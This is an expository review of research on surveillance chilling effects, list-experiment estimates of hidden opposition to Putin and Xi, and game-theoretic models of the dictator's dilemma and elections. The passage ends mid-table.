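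- They added the weekly number of news stories about Snowden and the NSA in each country. The estimates stayed exactly the same, but they could not have done otherwise. The story count is identical for every search term in a given country and week, so it can't explain why risky terms fell more than harmless ones. It also doesn't measure coverage of other news.

Fading interest in terrorism is a weaker explanation for the fall in embarrassing searches abroad, because people in ten countries had no obvious reason to lose interest in eating disorders and bombs at the same time. American users' searches fell only on subjects linked to the government, so for them the best available answer to the objection is the narrower time window. It weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because interest in the bombing may still have been fading in May.

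### Speaking less

Someone who reads less about a subject may still talk about it freely. In *Under Surveillance*, Stoycheff (2016) studied speech by combining a reminder of government surveillance with a test of Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, 255 participants saw a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State group in Iraq. Those who considered surveillance justified were more willing to speak when they thought the majority agreed with them and less willing when they thought it didn't. The pattern was weaker among people who merely tolerated surveillance.

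These two groups made up most of the participants. If the result holds outside the experiment, surveillance could make a majority opinion look more dominant than it is. The people most affected would also be those who support the monitor's methods, and a government might not suspect them of hiding disagreement. But participants responded to an invented post, and what they said they would do may differ from what they do on their own accounts. Penney's *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, a survey about four hypothetical situations, has the same weakness.

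A Pew Research survey reported in The Week's *Poll* found that 86% of Americans were willing to discuss the Snowden story in person, while only 42% of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about it. This gap is much larger than any effect in the search data, but the survey compares two settings rather than two levels of surveillance. Many people prefer to keep politics off social media for reasons unrelated to the NSA.

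### Hong Kong after the national security law

Knowing that a government collects everyone's data is different from knowing that it arrests people for what they post. *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017) discusses the view that mass digital surveillance frightens people less than a police car at the roadside, because the surveillance doesn't signal an interest in any particular person. Hong Kong's national security law, which took effect on 30 June 2020, sent a more direct signal. It banned secession, subversion and other offences in broad terms, and police made at least 100 arrests under it in six months, at least 24 of them involving speech.

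In the days before Beijing passed the national security law for Hong Kong, Twitter users noticed that they were losing followers as others closed their accounts in anticipation, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Hongkongers purge social media, delete accounts as Beijing passes national security law* (2020).

Wang and Mayer (2022), in *Self-Censorship Under Law*, measured the reaction on Twitter. They took archived posts from 2019 and checked in 2022 which were still online. They identified users' cities from the locations on their profiles.

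| | Hong Kong | Taipei | New York | Tokyo | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts made private | 8.9% | 11.1% | 5.5% | 7.3% | 6.6% |
| Accounts deleted | 14.9% | 11.9% | 10.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Posts deleted from accounts still public | 34.1% | 33.9% | 28.6% | 27.9% | 15.0% |

Hong Kong users were about six percentage points more likely to delete posts than users in New York and Tokyo. Wang and Mayer emphasise that they were more than twice as likely to do so as the random sample. But New Yorkers were nearly twice as likely as the random sample to delete posts, and the Hong Kong law can hardly be the reason, so the random sample must differ from the city samples in some other way.

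The Taipei result is harder to interpret. Wang and Mayer point out that the law also covers speech outside Hong Kong, so Taiwanese people who travel to China may have deleted posts out of caution. In that case the law affected Taipei too, which makes it a poor comparison. Or something else the two cities share could explain why both deletion rates were high.

The deletions also don't look very selective. About 36% of Hong Kong users' posts containing politically sensitive keywords had become inaccessible, compared with 29% in New York, but so had about 56% of all posts by Hong Kong users, counting private and deleted accounts. The figures don't show that people targeted political posts, though worried users may have wiped everything instead of searching for risky ones.

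The evidence on new posts is stronger. Wang and Mayer studied about seven million posts by 1,500 Hong Kong Twitter users from January 2019 to mid-2022. The share containing sensitive keywords rose in the summer of 2020, dropped quickly after July and never returned to its earlier level. The share about games, music, food and travel stayed fairly steady, so people had not simply lost interest in Twitter. In a random sample of 1,500 users from elsewhere, the share of posts on sensitive subjects sometimes returned to earlier levels.

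Hong Kong's mass protests of 2019 complicate this comparison because they gave people much more to say about politics, so some decline would have followed when they ended. But the protests had subsided by the end of 2019, and the sharp drop came after the law. The data may understate the change. Wang and Mayer collected the posts in August 2022, after users had deleted some of their older ones. If the deleted posts included sensitive ones from before the law, the level before the law would look lower than it was.

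Posts about the coronavirus also did not increase during Hong Kong's largest outbreak, in March 2022, although in the random sample such posts generally tracked outbreaks after the first wave of interest. Wang and Mayer did not expect this and did not establish the cause. If people had also become cautious about discussing disease, the authorities would have lost information that they needed and that had little to do with secession.

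Some speech may have moved out of public view instead of disappearing. Chiu and Ye's *Hongkongers, spooked by Beijing's new national security law, are scrubbing their digital footprints* describes people turning to encrypted messaging apps and to VPNs, which hide a user's internet traffic. Someone who monitored only public posts could not tell whether people had moved their conversations or stopped talking.

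### Weak effects and backlash

Some studies have found little or no chilling effect. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* describes a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans in which 70.7% believed that the US government was monitoring what Muslims did online, but 89.1% said that they had not changed their behaviour. These answers may be honest, but people who have become careful because of government surveillance also have a reason not to admit it to a stranger. When asked the safer question of whether they knew of other Muslims who had changed their behaviour, 77.2% said no. This gives some support to the null result, although few people know what their friends have stopped searching for.

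Surveys can also overstate self-censorship. Marthews and Tucker cite one by PEN, an American writers' organisation, in which 28% of respondents said they had censored themselves after the Snowden disclosures. Writers worried about surveillance may have been more likely to reply. An experiment that Penney cites avoids both problems by observing behaviour directly. It found that the risk of embarrassing exposure online did not make people's behaviour less varied.

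It is also uncertain how long the effects last. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* describes the fall in Google searches as reversing after a few months, but the 2015 version of the paper doesn't show a recovery by December 2013. Its estimate for the United States is about the same for the first five weeks as for the rest of the year, and its estimate for other countries is larger over the longer period. Neither this study nor Penney's continues past August 2014.

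The Gaza war brought more than a million views to Wikipedia's article on Hamas a year after the Snowden disclosures. Penney suggests that people's curiosity may have overcome their fear, or that the war may have attracted new readers who had never worried about surveillance.

Open opposition to the surveillance grew. In Pew surveys that Marthews and Tucker cite, the share of Americans who disapproved of it rose from 44% in July 2013 to 53% in January 2014. In March 2015 the foundation that runs Wikipedia and eight other organisations sued the NSA, arguing that its surveillance had a chilling effect on users. A judge dismissed the case that October without ruling on whether the surveillance was legal. The same disclosures could make people more cautious about reading on terrorism and more outspoken about the NSA, possibly because criticising the agency felt safer than looking up information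 about bombs.

### Silence is not false approval

It matters to a monitor whether people stop reading, stop speaking or say things they don't believe. Suppose 1,000 people would each normally post once about a new law, which 600 oppose and 400 support. The table shows what happens if half the opponents change their behaviour.

| What 300 critics do | Posts the monitor sees | Share in favour | What is missing |
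|---|---|---|---|
| Stop reading about the law | 1,000 | 40% | Searches and page views |
| Stop posting | 700 | 57% | 300 posts |
| Post praise instead | 1,000 | 70% | Nothing |

If people read less but don't change what they say, the monitor still gets an accurate picture of their opinions, at least at first, but underestimates how much they want to know. Over time, critics may also become less well informed. Silence and false praise both make support look stronger than it is, but only silence lowers the number of posts.

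The Wikipedia and Google studies concern reading and searching, while Stoycheff's experiment and the Hong Kong data concern speech. In the Hong Kong study, Wang and Mayer counted keywords without separating praise from criticism, so they couldn't tell whether some users had begun to support the government in public. None of these studies can be used to calculate the falsification rate, the share of opponents who claim to be supporters. It could be zero even in a country where visits to articles on terrorism fell by a quarter.

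## How much surveys overstate support for governments

An ordinary survey records only what people are willing to say, so researchers can't calculate the falsification rate from it alone. They also need an estimate of what the same people would say if nobody could trace their answers. Political scientists who study authoritarian governments have mostly obtained this estimate with a *list experiment*, in which people say how many items on a list they agree with, but not which ones.

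### Counting without naming names

In early 2015, nearly nine in ten Russians told interviewers that they supported Vladimir Putin's actions as president. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, used list experiments to find out whether they meant it. Their follow-up article, *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023), describes the procedure.

In January 2015, researchers randomly divided about 1,600 people into two groups. One group saw the names of three politicians, Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov, who led parties that opposed the government in name but not much in practice. The other group saw the same three names and Putin's. Everyone said how many of the listed politicians they generally supported.

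People shown a list of three politicians reported supporting 1.11 of them on average, and people shown the same list plus Putin reported supporting 1.92. Chance decided who saw which list, so the two groups should have supported the first three politicians about equally, and the extra 0.81 must come from Putin. Each person who reports supporting him adds one to the second group's total, so an average increase of 0.81 means that an estimated 81% support him.

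When interviewers asked directly, 86% said they supported Putin. The list estimate was 81%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 91%, so the five-point gap is small compared with the uncertainty. With a second list, which named him alongside the past leaders Joseph Stalin, Leonid Brezhnev and Boris Yeltsin, the estimate was 79%. In March the estimates from the two lists were 80% and 79%, against 88% for the direct question. The researchers concluded that most of his support was genuine.

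The method protects people because most answers are ambiguous. Someone who says they support two of the four politicians may mean Putin and Zyuganov, or Zyuganov and Mironov. But someone who says "none" reveals that they don't support Putin, so a nervous person might say "one" instead. This matters in Russia, where most politicians are unpopular, although Frye and colleagues found little sign that it changed their estimates much.

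*When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024) points to the further assumption that everyone who misreports does so in the same direction. If some Russians hid their dislike of Putin from the interviewer while others hid their support from a relative in the next room, the two errors would partly cancel, and respondents would seem more honest than they were.

Protecting respondents' privacy also makes estimates less precise. In a list experiment, only half the sample sees the name being studied, and the other names add noise. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) reports that a typical survey of 2,000 people has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points for a direct question and 4.1 for a list experiment. A list experiment would need about 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. Randomized response, which mixes chance into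 each person's answer, is also less precise than a direct question.

### The placebo lists

Frye and colleagues repeated their list experiments in November 2020 and February 2021. The security services had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020, and the authorities arrested him in January 2021 when he returned to Russia. By November, Putin's support had fallen to 63% when people were asked directly, while two list experiments put it at 54% and 50%. In February the direct figure was still 63%, but one list experiment put his support at 40%.

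These figures may underestimate Putin's support, because people may lose count or stop thinking carefully as a list gets longer. The list with Putin on it is always one name longer, so undercounting lowers the estimate of his support even if nobody is afraid. This error is called *artificial deflation*. Without it, the figures would mean that Putin had lost his majority and that more than a fifth of the population was lying about supporting him.

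Researchers can test the list method with a *placebo list*, which repeats the experiment with a figure about whom nobody has much reason to lie. Any difference between the list and the direct question then suggests a fault in the method. In 2015 the placebo was the former Cuban leader Fidel Castro. When asked directly, 60% of respondents said they supported him, and the list estimate was nine points lower. In 2021 the researchers used Castro again, along with Brezhnev and Pavel Grudinin, a businessman who had been the Communist Party's candidate for president.

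| Survey | Figure | Asked directly | List estimate | Fall in points | Share of reported support lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Putin (two lists) | 63% | 40%, 44% | 23, 19 | 37%, 30% |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% | 22 | 39% |
| June 2021 | Putin (two lists) | 69% | 46%, 48% | 23, 21 | 33%, 30% |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% | 22 | 36% |
| June 2021 | Grudinin | 30% | 18% | 12 | 40% |
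| June 2022 | Putin, list of leaders | 84% | 63% | 21 | 25% |
| June 2022 | Castro, list of leaders | 54% | 40% | 14 | 26% |
| June 2022 | Putin, list of statements | 84% | 55% | 29 | 35% |
| June 2022 | Castro, list of statements | 54% | 23% | 31 | 57% |

The last two rows come from a different kind of list, which the researchers added to check whether lists of politicians were unusually prone to undercounting. In the list that included Putin, the other items were statements about reading newspapers, being able to name the country's chief constitutional judge and being satisfied with one's income. Undercounting was worse with these lists.

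### What remains after subtracting the placebo

The simplest correction is to subtract Castro's fall from Putin's. For June 2022, this leaves 7 points of possible falsification on the lists of leaders (21 minus 14) and −2 points on the lists of statements (29 minus 31). Both results are very uncertain because each combines the errors of two noisy experiments. If those errors are independent, the published confidence intervals imply ranges of about −5 to 19 points for the lists of leaders and −15 to 11 for the lists of statements. Both ranges are compatible with no falsification, and the range for the lists of leaders is also compatible with substantial falsification.

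Subtraction works only if undercounting removes the same number of points from every politician. It might instead remove the same share of each one's supporters, since someone who supports nobody on the list has nothing to undercount. The last column of the table shows these shares, and in every comparison the placebo figure lost at least as large a share as Putin did. If undercounting is proportional in this way, there is no sign of hidden opposition in the lists. Frye and colleagues add that undercounting may differ between politicians in ways nobody understands, in which case these lists can't measure anyone's support.

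They lean towards the view that Putin is about as popular as the polls suggest, because the other explanation requires stranger assumptions. If fear caused the falls in measured support, Russians must also have been afraid to admit that they disliked Castro, Brezhnev and Grudinin. A very cautious person might praise dead communist leaders to be safe, but would be unlikely to praise Grudinin, a candidate from outside Putin's camp.

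Navalny's results are also hard to explain by fear. Soon after his arrest, three list estimates put his support at 21%, 15% and 23%, close to the 20% to 22% who expressed it directly. If the lists are accurate, Russians felt free to give their opinion of a jailed opposition leader but not of Castro. If the lists undercount support for everyone, Putin's popularity is real, but some Russians were hiding their support for Navalny, his main opponent.

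The lists are more useful for measuring change. Between June 2021 and June 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin's support rose by 15 points on the direct question and by 15 to 17 points on the lists. If fear had produced the increase, support should have risen more on the direct question than on the lists. The similar rises suggest that many Russians really rallied to him, provided undercounting stayed the same and people trusted the list to hide their answers.

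It isn't clear why undercounting grew after 2015. The polling company, the Levada Center, had switched from paper to tablets and taken over random assignment from the researchers, but neither change obviously explains the increase. In online surveys, Buckley and colleagues found that a similar list overstated support for Putin.

None of these methods reaches people who refuse to be interviewed. The share who agreed to take part fell from 54% in June 2021 to 43% in June 2022. If opponents of the war were more likely to refuse, both the direct question and the list would have overstated Putin's support.

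### China in 2020

Two online surveys in China in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 respondents, found much larger gaps between direct answers and list estimates than the 2015 Russian experiments did. About 95% of respondents said directly that they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, but the list estimate was 65% to 70%. Between 90% and 94% agreed directly that the government worked for the people, compared with a list estimate of about 65%. Between 85% and 89% said directly that China's system of government was the best they could think of, compared with a list estimate of just over 50%.

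The researchers give the average gap as 28.5 points in their article's introduction and 25.5 in its conclusion. The rounded results above imply an average of about 30, closer to the first figure. The researchers also describe the Chinese gap as nearly three times the Russian one, but that comparison uses Russian results from 2015. The Russian gaps in 2021 and 2022 were between 19 and 29 points, much like the Chinese ones.

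The Chinese study had no placebo list, so nobody knows how much of its gap comes from undercounting. Its lists mixed political statements with everyday ones, such as liking nature or eating out every day. The Russian lists had a similar format, and on those, support for Castro fell by 31 points. If Chinese respondents undercounted as badly, that could explain the whole gap. The Chinese lists passed a standard statistical test for design faults, but Blair and colleagues report that 160 of 166 list experiments pass it. Frye and colleagues also found few faults in their own lists with such checks, though their placebos showed that the estimates were too low.

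The Chinese surveys included a check for careless answers. Respondents answered direct questions about three harmless subjects, including hiking and travel, and later saw the same subjects in a list. About half failed the check. Removing them made little difference to the results, but people who can count three harmless items correctly may still undercount when there are four.

The surveys' strongest evidence of concealment comes from questions about protest. When asked directly, 64% of respondents said they would not join a protest against the government, and 8% of those people, or about 5% of the whole sample, gave fear as the reason. On the list, nearly 40% agreed that fear would keep them from protesting. Undercounting lowers list estimates, so it can't explain why the list figure is higher.

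Two other things might explain the gap between the direct answers and the list estimates. The direct question made people choose between fear and support for the government's policies, whereas the lists presented these as separate statements, so someone who felt both could agree with both. Random answers could also have contributed. Frye and colleagues cite a model in which random errors pull every list estimate towards 50%. If half of the respondents answered at random, a true 5% would appear as about 28% and a true 94% as 72%. The Russian placebo results don't fit this model, since Grudinin's support moved away from 50%, from 30% to 18%. In China every estimate did move towards 50%, but the results held up after the researchers removed careless respondents, so random answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

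The researchers treat 50% to 70% as the most support the Chinese Communist Party could have, because some people may fear online surveillance even when answering a list question. They point out that support was lowest on the questions that implicated Xi least. But the questions ranked in the same order by support when asked directly, so respondents may like the leader more than the system. The range is an upper limit only if the list method misses few supporters, which nobody can determine without a placebo.

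### Other Chinese lists

Earlier list experiments in China gave a wide range of results. Tang added one to the 2012–13 World Values Survey, in which interviewers met a nationally representative sample in person. The list experiment put trust in the central government at 88%, compared with 92% when people answered directly. The researchers who ran the 2020 surveys argue that Tang's list offered too little privacy. Some of its items, such as attending a sports match every week, were facts that others could check. Interviewers elsewhere have also seen people count list items on their fingers.

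Online surveys have found larger gaps. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) used four list experiments and found that direct questions overstated support by 16 to 22 points. The 2019 published version reports a gap of 25 points for confidence in the central government, according to *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022). Online samples in China are usually younger and better educated than the population, which may explain some of the difference from Tang's result. Opinion or fear may also have changed between the surveys.

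In their own survey, in spring 2018, Nicholson and Huang asked 1,602 internet users about several subjects, including trust in the central government and in local government. The list experiments for both used the same four comparison items: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police. Trust in the central government was 90.4% when people were asked directly and 76.7% in the list experiment, while trust in local government fell only from 72.3% to 67%.

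The two lists were the same length and differed in only one item, so undercounting should have affected both about equally, and the local government result can serve as a rough placebo. Subtracting its 5.3-point fall from the 13.7-point fall for the central government leaves about 8 points that might reflect extra caution about Beijing. But with only about 530 people in each group, chance could also produce a difference of that size.

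The survey took place soon after China removed presidential term limits. Among people who took a side, 59.6% said directly that they supported the change, but the list estimate of support was 22.6 points lower, at 37%. Among those who answered "neither support nor oppose", the list estimate was 44%. Many people who disliked the change may therefore have censored themselves by choosing the neutral answer rather than falsely claiming to support it.

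Fear doesn't explain all of the false trust. Nicholson and Huang also measured *self-monitoring*, the tendency to adjust one's behaviour to make a good impression. People high in this trait overstated their trust in the central government more than others did, but the trait made no clear difference to what they said about local government or the term limit. Some Chinese citizens may praise the central government because criticizing it seems improper.

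### The average across countries

Blair and colleagues gathered list experiments conducted up to the end of 2017 and compared 264 of them with direct questions. In 21 studies of support for authoritarian governments or their leaders, direct questions produced estimates of support that were on average 14 points higher than those from list experiments, with a 95% interval of 7 to 21 points. The gap varied so much between studies that this average is a poor predictor of the gap in any one country. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, which corrects one of the ranges in the article, estimates that half of such gaps lie between 4.5 and 23.9 points and 95% lie between −14 and 42.

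The average assumes that the lists work as intended, so some of it may be artificial deflation. Nine studies of racial prejudice in the same meta-analysis offer a way to judge how much. In those studies, lists found about 4 points less prejudice than direct questions did. Few people exaggerate their racism to an interviewer, so undercounting by the lists is a plausible explanation, although the difference could be due to chance.

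In 13 studies where researchers expected people to hide their opposition to an authoritarian government, the lists gave estimates of opposition about 8 points higher than direct questions did. Undercounting would have lowered those estimates, so these studies are better evidence of fear than the 21 that produced the 14-point average. However, their interval runs from zero to 16 points.

Many of the experiments were too small to be useful. Blair and colleagues calculate that in 98 of the 264, asking people directly would probably have given an answer closer to the truth. With 1,000 respondents, a list experiment can reliably detect false answers only if they shift the result by about 16 points, which is more than the average gap for authoritarian governments.

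*Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) argues that falsification may be less common than researchers have assumed and that direct questions sometimes work better than list experiments. It draws partly on the Russian placebo results and partly on evidence about people who refuse to answer.

### Refusing to answer

Shen and Truex (2020), in *In Search of Self-Censorship*, reasoned that if people were afraid of questions about their government, more of them would say "don't know" or give no answer. Some people always skip questions because they have no opinion, so the researchers compared two averages from the World Values Survey:

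self-censorship index = refusal rate on questions about the government − refusal rate on harmless questions

The index is the average percentage of missing answers on questions about the government minus the average percentage on harmless questions. The government questions cover confidence in the government, the state of democracy and respect for human rights. The harmless ones cover trust in other people, satisfaction with life and confidence in television. If 10% of answers were missing on the government questions and 4% on the harmless ones, the index would be 6 points.

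The self-censorship score averaged 2.2 points in surveys from authoritarian countries and 1.4 in full democracies. A few countries accounted for most of the difference. China had some of the highest scores in 2001, 2007 and 2012, while surveys in Singapore, Thailand and Zimbabwe gave little sign of self-censorship. Scores were about 2 to 4 points lower in authoritarian countries that elected their ruler than in those that didn't. More repressive governments did not clearly have higher scores, though the survey did not cover some of the most repressive, such as North Korea's.

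Shen and Truex conclude that people in most authoritarian countries are probably not pretending on a large scale to like governments they hate. This doesn't necessarily follow, because when nearly everyone else expresses confidence in the government, "don't know" may look suspicious, and a frightened person might prefer to give the expected answer. A country could then have few refusals but many false answers. Shen and Truex themselves call their index, which measures self-censorship, an indirect guide to falsification.

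Within China, refusal was more common among women, older people, rural residents, the less educated and people outside the party. By contrast, a study by Jiang and Yang, summarised by Shen and Truex, found that people with high incomes and more education were the most likely to falsify their answers after the party removed its Shanghai secretary, Chen Liangyu, in 2006. People's answers to sensitive and harmless questions about the regime moved apart after the purge, which Jiang and Yang took as a sign of falsification.

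Shen and Truex suggest that different events may affect different groups. It is also possible that people with little status stay silent, while those with more to lose give the approved answer. Comparing answers before and after the purge has an advantage over a single survey, because habitual politeness is less likely to explain a sudden change. However, the comparison can show only that falsification increased, not how common it was beforehand.

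In an experiment that Shen and Truex also mention, Chinese respondents did not give more politically correct answers when researchers told them that the survey was connected to the Communist Party. Either they weren't afraid or they already assumed that the party could see their answers.

### The interviewer's pen

Blair and colleagues argue that people misreport only if they have an audience in mind, believe it could learn their answer, think they know which answer it prefers and expect some bad consequence for giving a different one. Asking the question through a list makes it harder for the audience to learn a person's answer. Researchers can also change which audience people have in mind, and Nicaragua's February 1990 election gave them a reason to try this.

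Before Nicaragua's 1990 election, several respected polls showed the governing Sandinistas well ahead. Envío's *After the Poll Wars* (1990) lists leads of 16 points in a poll for the Washington Post and ABC News, 18 for Univision and up to 36 for the Central American University. The opposition coalition, UNO, won by 55% to 41%, as polls sponsored by the opposition newspaper La Prensa had correctly predicted it would win. Marvin Saballos, who ran one of the polling firms, believed that people had told each interviewer what they thought that interviewer wanted to hear.

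Researchers investigating the failed polls tested whether the interviewer's pen could influence answers by suggesting a political allegiance. Caracas Chronicles' *How We're Like Nicaragua in 1990, and How We're Not* (2012) says the cue was the pen's colour and presents the research as evidence that voters were very sensitive to signs of bias. It may be mistaken about the colour. In *Pens, polls, and theories*, a reply to a critic who had also described the cue as colour, the researchers said they had used capital letters, not colours, to indicate the two parties.

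Because only the pen differs, an experiment of this kind can show that people adapt their answers to the interviewer, but not whether they do so from fear of punishment or only to be agreeable. It also can't rule out that voters changed their minds late. The university's pollsters had put firm Sandinista support at 41%, which matched the party's share of the vote. They argued that undecided voters turned against the government when President Daniel Ortega failed to end military conscription at a rally four days before the election. Envío, which belonged to the same university, found this explanation appealing but noted that people might still be telling those pollsters what they wanted to hear.

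### What can be said about each country

The researchers who ran the 2020 surveys in China call the gap in percentage points a "preference falsification rate", but the same gap implies a higher rate of false answers among opponents when there are fewer of them. Blair and colleagues note that the gap equals the share of opponents multiplied by the rate at which opponents give false answers, which is a rearrangement of the formula for reported approval. The table uses this relationship to calculate *f*, the share of opponents who report support, assuming the list estimate is accurate.

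| Survey | Subject | Asked directly | List estimate | Implied *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 81% | 26% |
| Russia, June 2022 | Putin, list of leaders | 84% | 63% | 57% |
| Russia, June 2022 | Putin, after subtracting Castro's fall | 84% | 77% | 30% |
| China, 2012–13 | Central government | 92% | 88% | 33% |
| China, 2018 | Central government | 90% | 77% | 59% |
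| China, 2018 | Local government | 72% | 67% | 16% |
| China, 2018 | Ending the term limit | 60% | 37% | 36% |
| China, 2020 | Xi Jinping | about 95% | about 67% | about 85% |

The 2018 results look different in this form. The term limit produced a larger gap than trust in the central government, which Nicholson and Huang took as a sign that the subject was especially sensitive. But it also had far more opponents, and a smaller share of them seem to have claimed support, perhaps partly because they could also hide their views by choosing the neutral answer.

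In Russia, most of Putin's reported support was probably real in 2015 and in mid-2022. The highest estimate of the gap in 2022 is 19 points, after subtracting the fall in Castro's support on the list of leaders. Even if that were the true gap, 65% of the people interviewed would have supported Putin, and just over half of his opponents would have been lying. The picture is less certain for early 2021, when his support was 63% by the direct question and 40% to 44% by the lists. Whether he had a majority then depends on how much of the gap came from the lists undercounting his supporters.

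For China, the list estimates consistently put support for the central government above half, but below the 90% or more that people report directly. The high refusal rates and the changed answers after the Shanghai purge also suggest that some people conceal their views, but how many is unknown. If the 2020 lists were accurate, more than four in five of Xi's opponents claimed to support him, but if they undercounted his support as much as the Russian list of statements did for Castro, there may have been no false support at all. A placebo list in China would help narrow that range.

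Nicaragua is the only one of the three cases where a secret ballot showed how wrong the polls were. They overstated the Sandinistas' margin by at least 30 points, but it is unclear from the vote how much of that error came from fear, from respondents' guesses about the interviewer, or from voters changing their minds.

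## Whether repression leaves a ruler ignorant and less secure

When pollsters overestimate a government's support, they publish a wrong number. A ruler who makes the same mistake may lose power. The dictator's dilemma, Wintrobe's claim that repression causes this mistake, rests on three premises:

1. Repression makes people hide their discontent.
2. Hidden discontent leaves the ruler ignorant of how much there is.
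3. That ignorance makes the ruler less secure.

Wintrobe, quoted by Gehlbach and colleagues, concludes that the greater a dictator's power, "the more reason he or she has to be afraid".

### Whether hidden discontent means an ignorant ruler

Evidence from Hong Kong and China suggests that people hide discontent from repressive governments, but it is less clear that more repression always makes them hide more. Shen and Truex found no clear link between how repressive a government was and how often its citizens avoided questions about it. In the model by Daymude and colleagues, an authority that punishes in proportion to the offence can still measure mild discontent accurately.

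In a 2022 version of their work, Gehlbach and colleagues argued that the dilemma disappears if a ruler can adjust punishment to produce any level of self-censorship. But to set the punishment correctly, a ruler would need to know how bold people are, and fear makes that hard to learn.

Rulers also have sources other than what people say in public, such as petitions and tolerated criticism. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) compares independent media with secret services and digital surveillance. Independent media inform the ruler, but they also tell citizens about the ruler's failures and about one another's anger. Secret services can keep their findings from the public, but a ruler who depends on them has to share power and money with them. The survey also cites evidence that dictatorships with more oil have less media freedom, a pattern that doesn't appear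 in democracies. It suggests that an oil-rich ruler can tolerate being poorly informed, while a poorer one needs the press to keep officials working properly.

### When the opposition is guessing too

Gehlbach and colleagues model the link between ignorance and insecurity as a game between a ruler and an opposition. The ruler is either popular or unpopular. Neither side knows which, but both start with the same estimate, *p*, of the chance that the ruler is popular. They then see a public signal, such as the mood of a rally. The signal always shows support if the ruler is popular, and shows it with probability *q* if the ruler is unpopular. Repression raises *q*. Unlike the falsification rate, which is the share of opponents who lie, *q* is the chance that the whole country appears supportive.

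The ruler then decides whether to mobilize the security forces. Mobilizing guarantees survival but is expensive, though less so in a more repressive state, which already has the forces on its payroll. Finally, the opposition decides whether to challenge the ruler. It gives up *k* to mount a challenge, on a scale where holding power is worth 1, and the challenge succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and has not mobilized.

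If the signal shows discontent, both sides know that the ruler is unpopular, so the ruler mobilizes and survives. If it shows support, both revise the chance that the ruler is popular to

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose that *p* is 0.3 and *k* is 0.4. The opposition will challenge a ruler who has not mobilized only if it thinks the chance that the ruler is popular is below 0.6. In 1,000 countries like this, 300 rulers are popular and 700 are not. If *q* is 0.2, the 300 popular rulers and 140 of the unpopular ones see support. The chance that one of these 440 rulers is popular is 0.68, so the opposition does not challenge. If *q* is 0.8, the 300 popular rulers and 560 of the unpopular ones see support. The chance falls to 0.35, so the opposition challenges unless the ruler mobilizes.

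What the ruler does then depends on the cost of mobilizing. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that this cost is 1 − *q*.

| *q* | Chance that a ruler who sees support is popular | Cost of mobilizing | What happens after a show of support | Rulers who fall, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 68% | 0.8 | Ruler does not mobilize, opposition stays home | 0 |
| 0.4 | 52% | 0.6 | Ruler does not mobilize, opposition challenges | 280 |
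| 0.8 | 35% | 0.2 | Ruler mobilizes, opposition stays home | 0 |

At a *q* of 0.4, mobilizing would give the ruler a payoff of only 0.4, while doing nothing gives a 52% chance of keeping power with no loss of payoff. The ruler therefore does nothing, betting that the applause is sincere, but the opposition bets otherwise and 280 unpopular rulers lose power. This case arises only when the ruler is fairly unlikely to be popular. As repression increases, a ruler who is more likely to be popular goes straight from ignoring the opposition to mobilizing against it.

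In this example, Wintrobe's conclusion is right only for moderate repression. Raising *q* from 0.2 to 0.4 puts rulers in danger, but raising it to 0.8 makes them safe again. Their ignorance then leads them to waste money on mobilizing rather than lose power, since 300 of the 860 rulers who mobilize after a show of support are popular and had nothing to fear.

The opposition's ignorance matters as much as the ruler's, because hidden discontent can protect a ruler provided it also misleads the people who might organise a revolt. At a *q* of 0.2, 140 unpopular rulers think they are probably popular, and they keep power because the opposition makes the same mistake. If only the opposition learned the truth, it could overthrow all of them. At a *q* of 0.8, the opposition no longer believes even the sincere applause for a popular ruler, who then has to pay for mobilization.

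Mobilization is more reliable in the model than in reality, because the model's forces always obey. Egorov and Sonin suggest that Ceaușescu overestimated his support in the army and security services as well as among the public. *[Replication] Calibrating the dictator's dilemma* rederives the published results and finds the proofs correct, but objects that a single measure of repression controls both how misleading the signals are and how easily the ruler can mobilize. A ruler with a large riot police and a good network of informers might be able to mobilize easily without being so ignorant. An appendix to the published article partly allows for this by giving the ruler private intelligence.

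### How elections can ease the dilemma

A ruler in the middle case needs good news that the opposition will believe. A partly competitive election can provide it. In the model, the ruler decides in advance how honest the election will be, for example by choosing which opposition candidates may stand and where observers may work. The best design for the ruler is one in which a popular ruler always wins and an unpopular one wins with probability

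[k / (1 − k)] × [p / (1 − p)] / q

At a *q* of 0.4, this is about 71%. Of the rulers who see support, all 300 popular ones win, along with 200 of the 280 unpopular ones. Exactly 60% of the winners are popular, which is just enough to keep the opposition at home. The other 80 unpopular rulers lose the election and fall, whereas all 280 would fall if there were no election.

Elections make rulers better off but not always safer. At a *q* of 0.6, a ruler without elections would mobilize and survive. With elections, the ruler would rather risk losing than bear the burden of mobilizing, and 220 of the 1,000 fall. Gehlbach and colleagues mention Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland and Augusto Pinochet in Chile as rulers who lost such votes. According to *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman, 2020), Pinochet's team had seen Ferdinand Marcos disgraced by a fraudulent election in the Philippines and decided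 that their best defence was to make fraud impossible. That would have made a victory convincing, but Pinochet lost.

Elections can also change how repressive a ruler wants to be. Suppose that the ruler can choose *q*, up to a limit set by money, technology or foreign pressure. With the same assumptions as before, the ruler's best choices are:

| Highest possible *q* | Choice without elections | Choice with elections |
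|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
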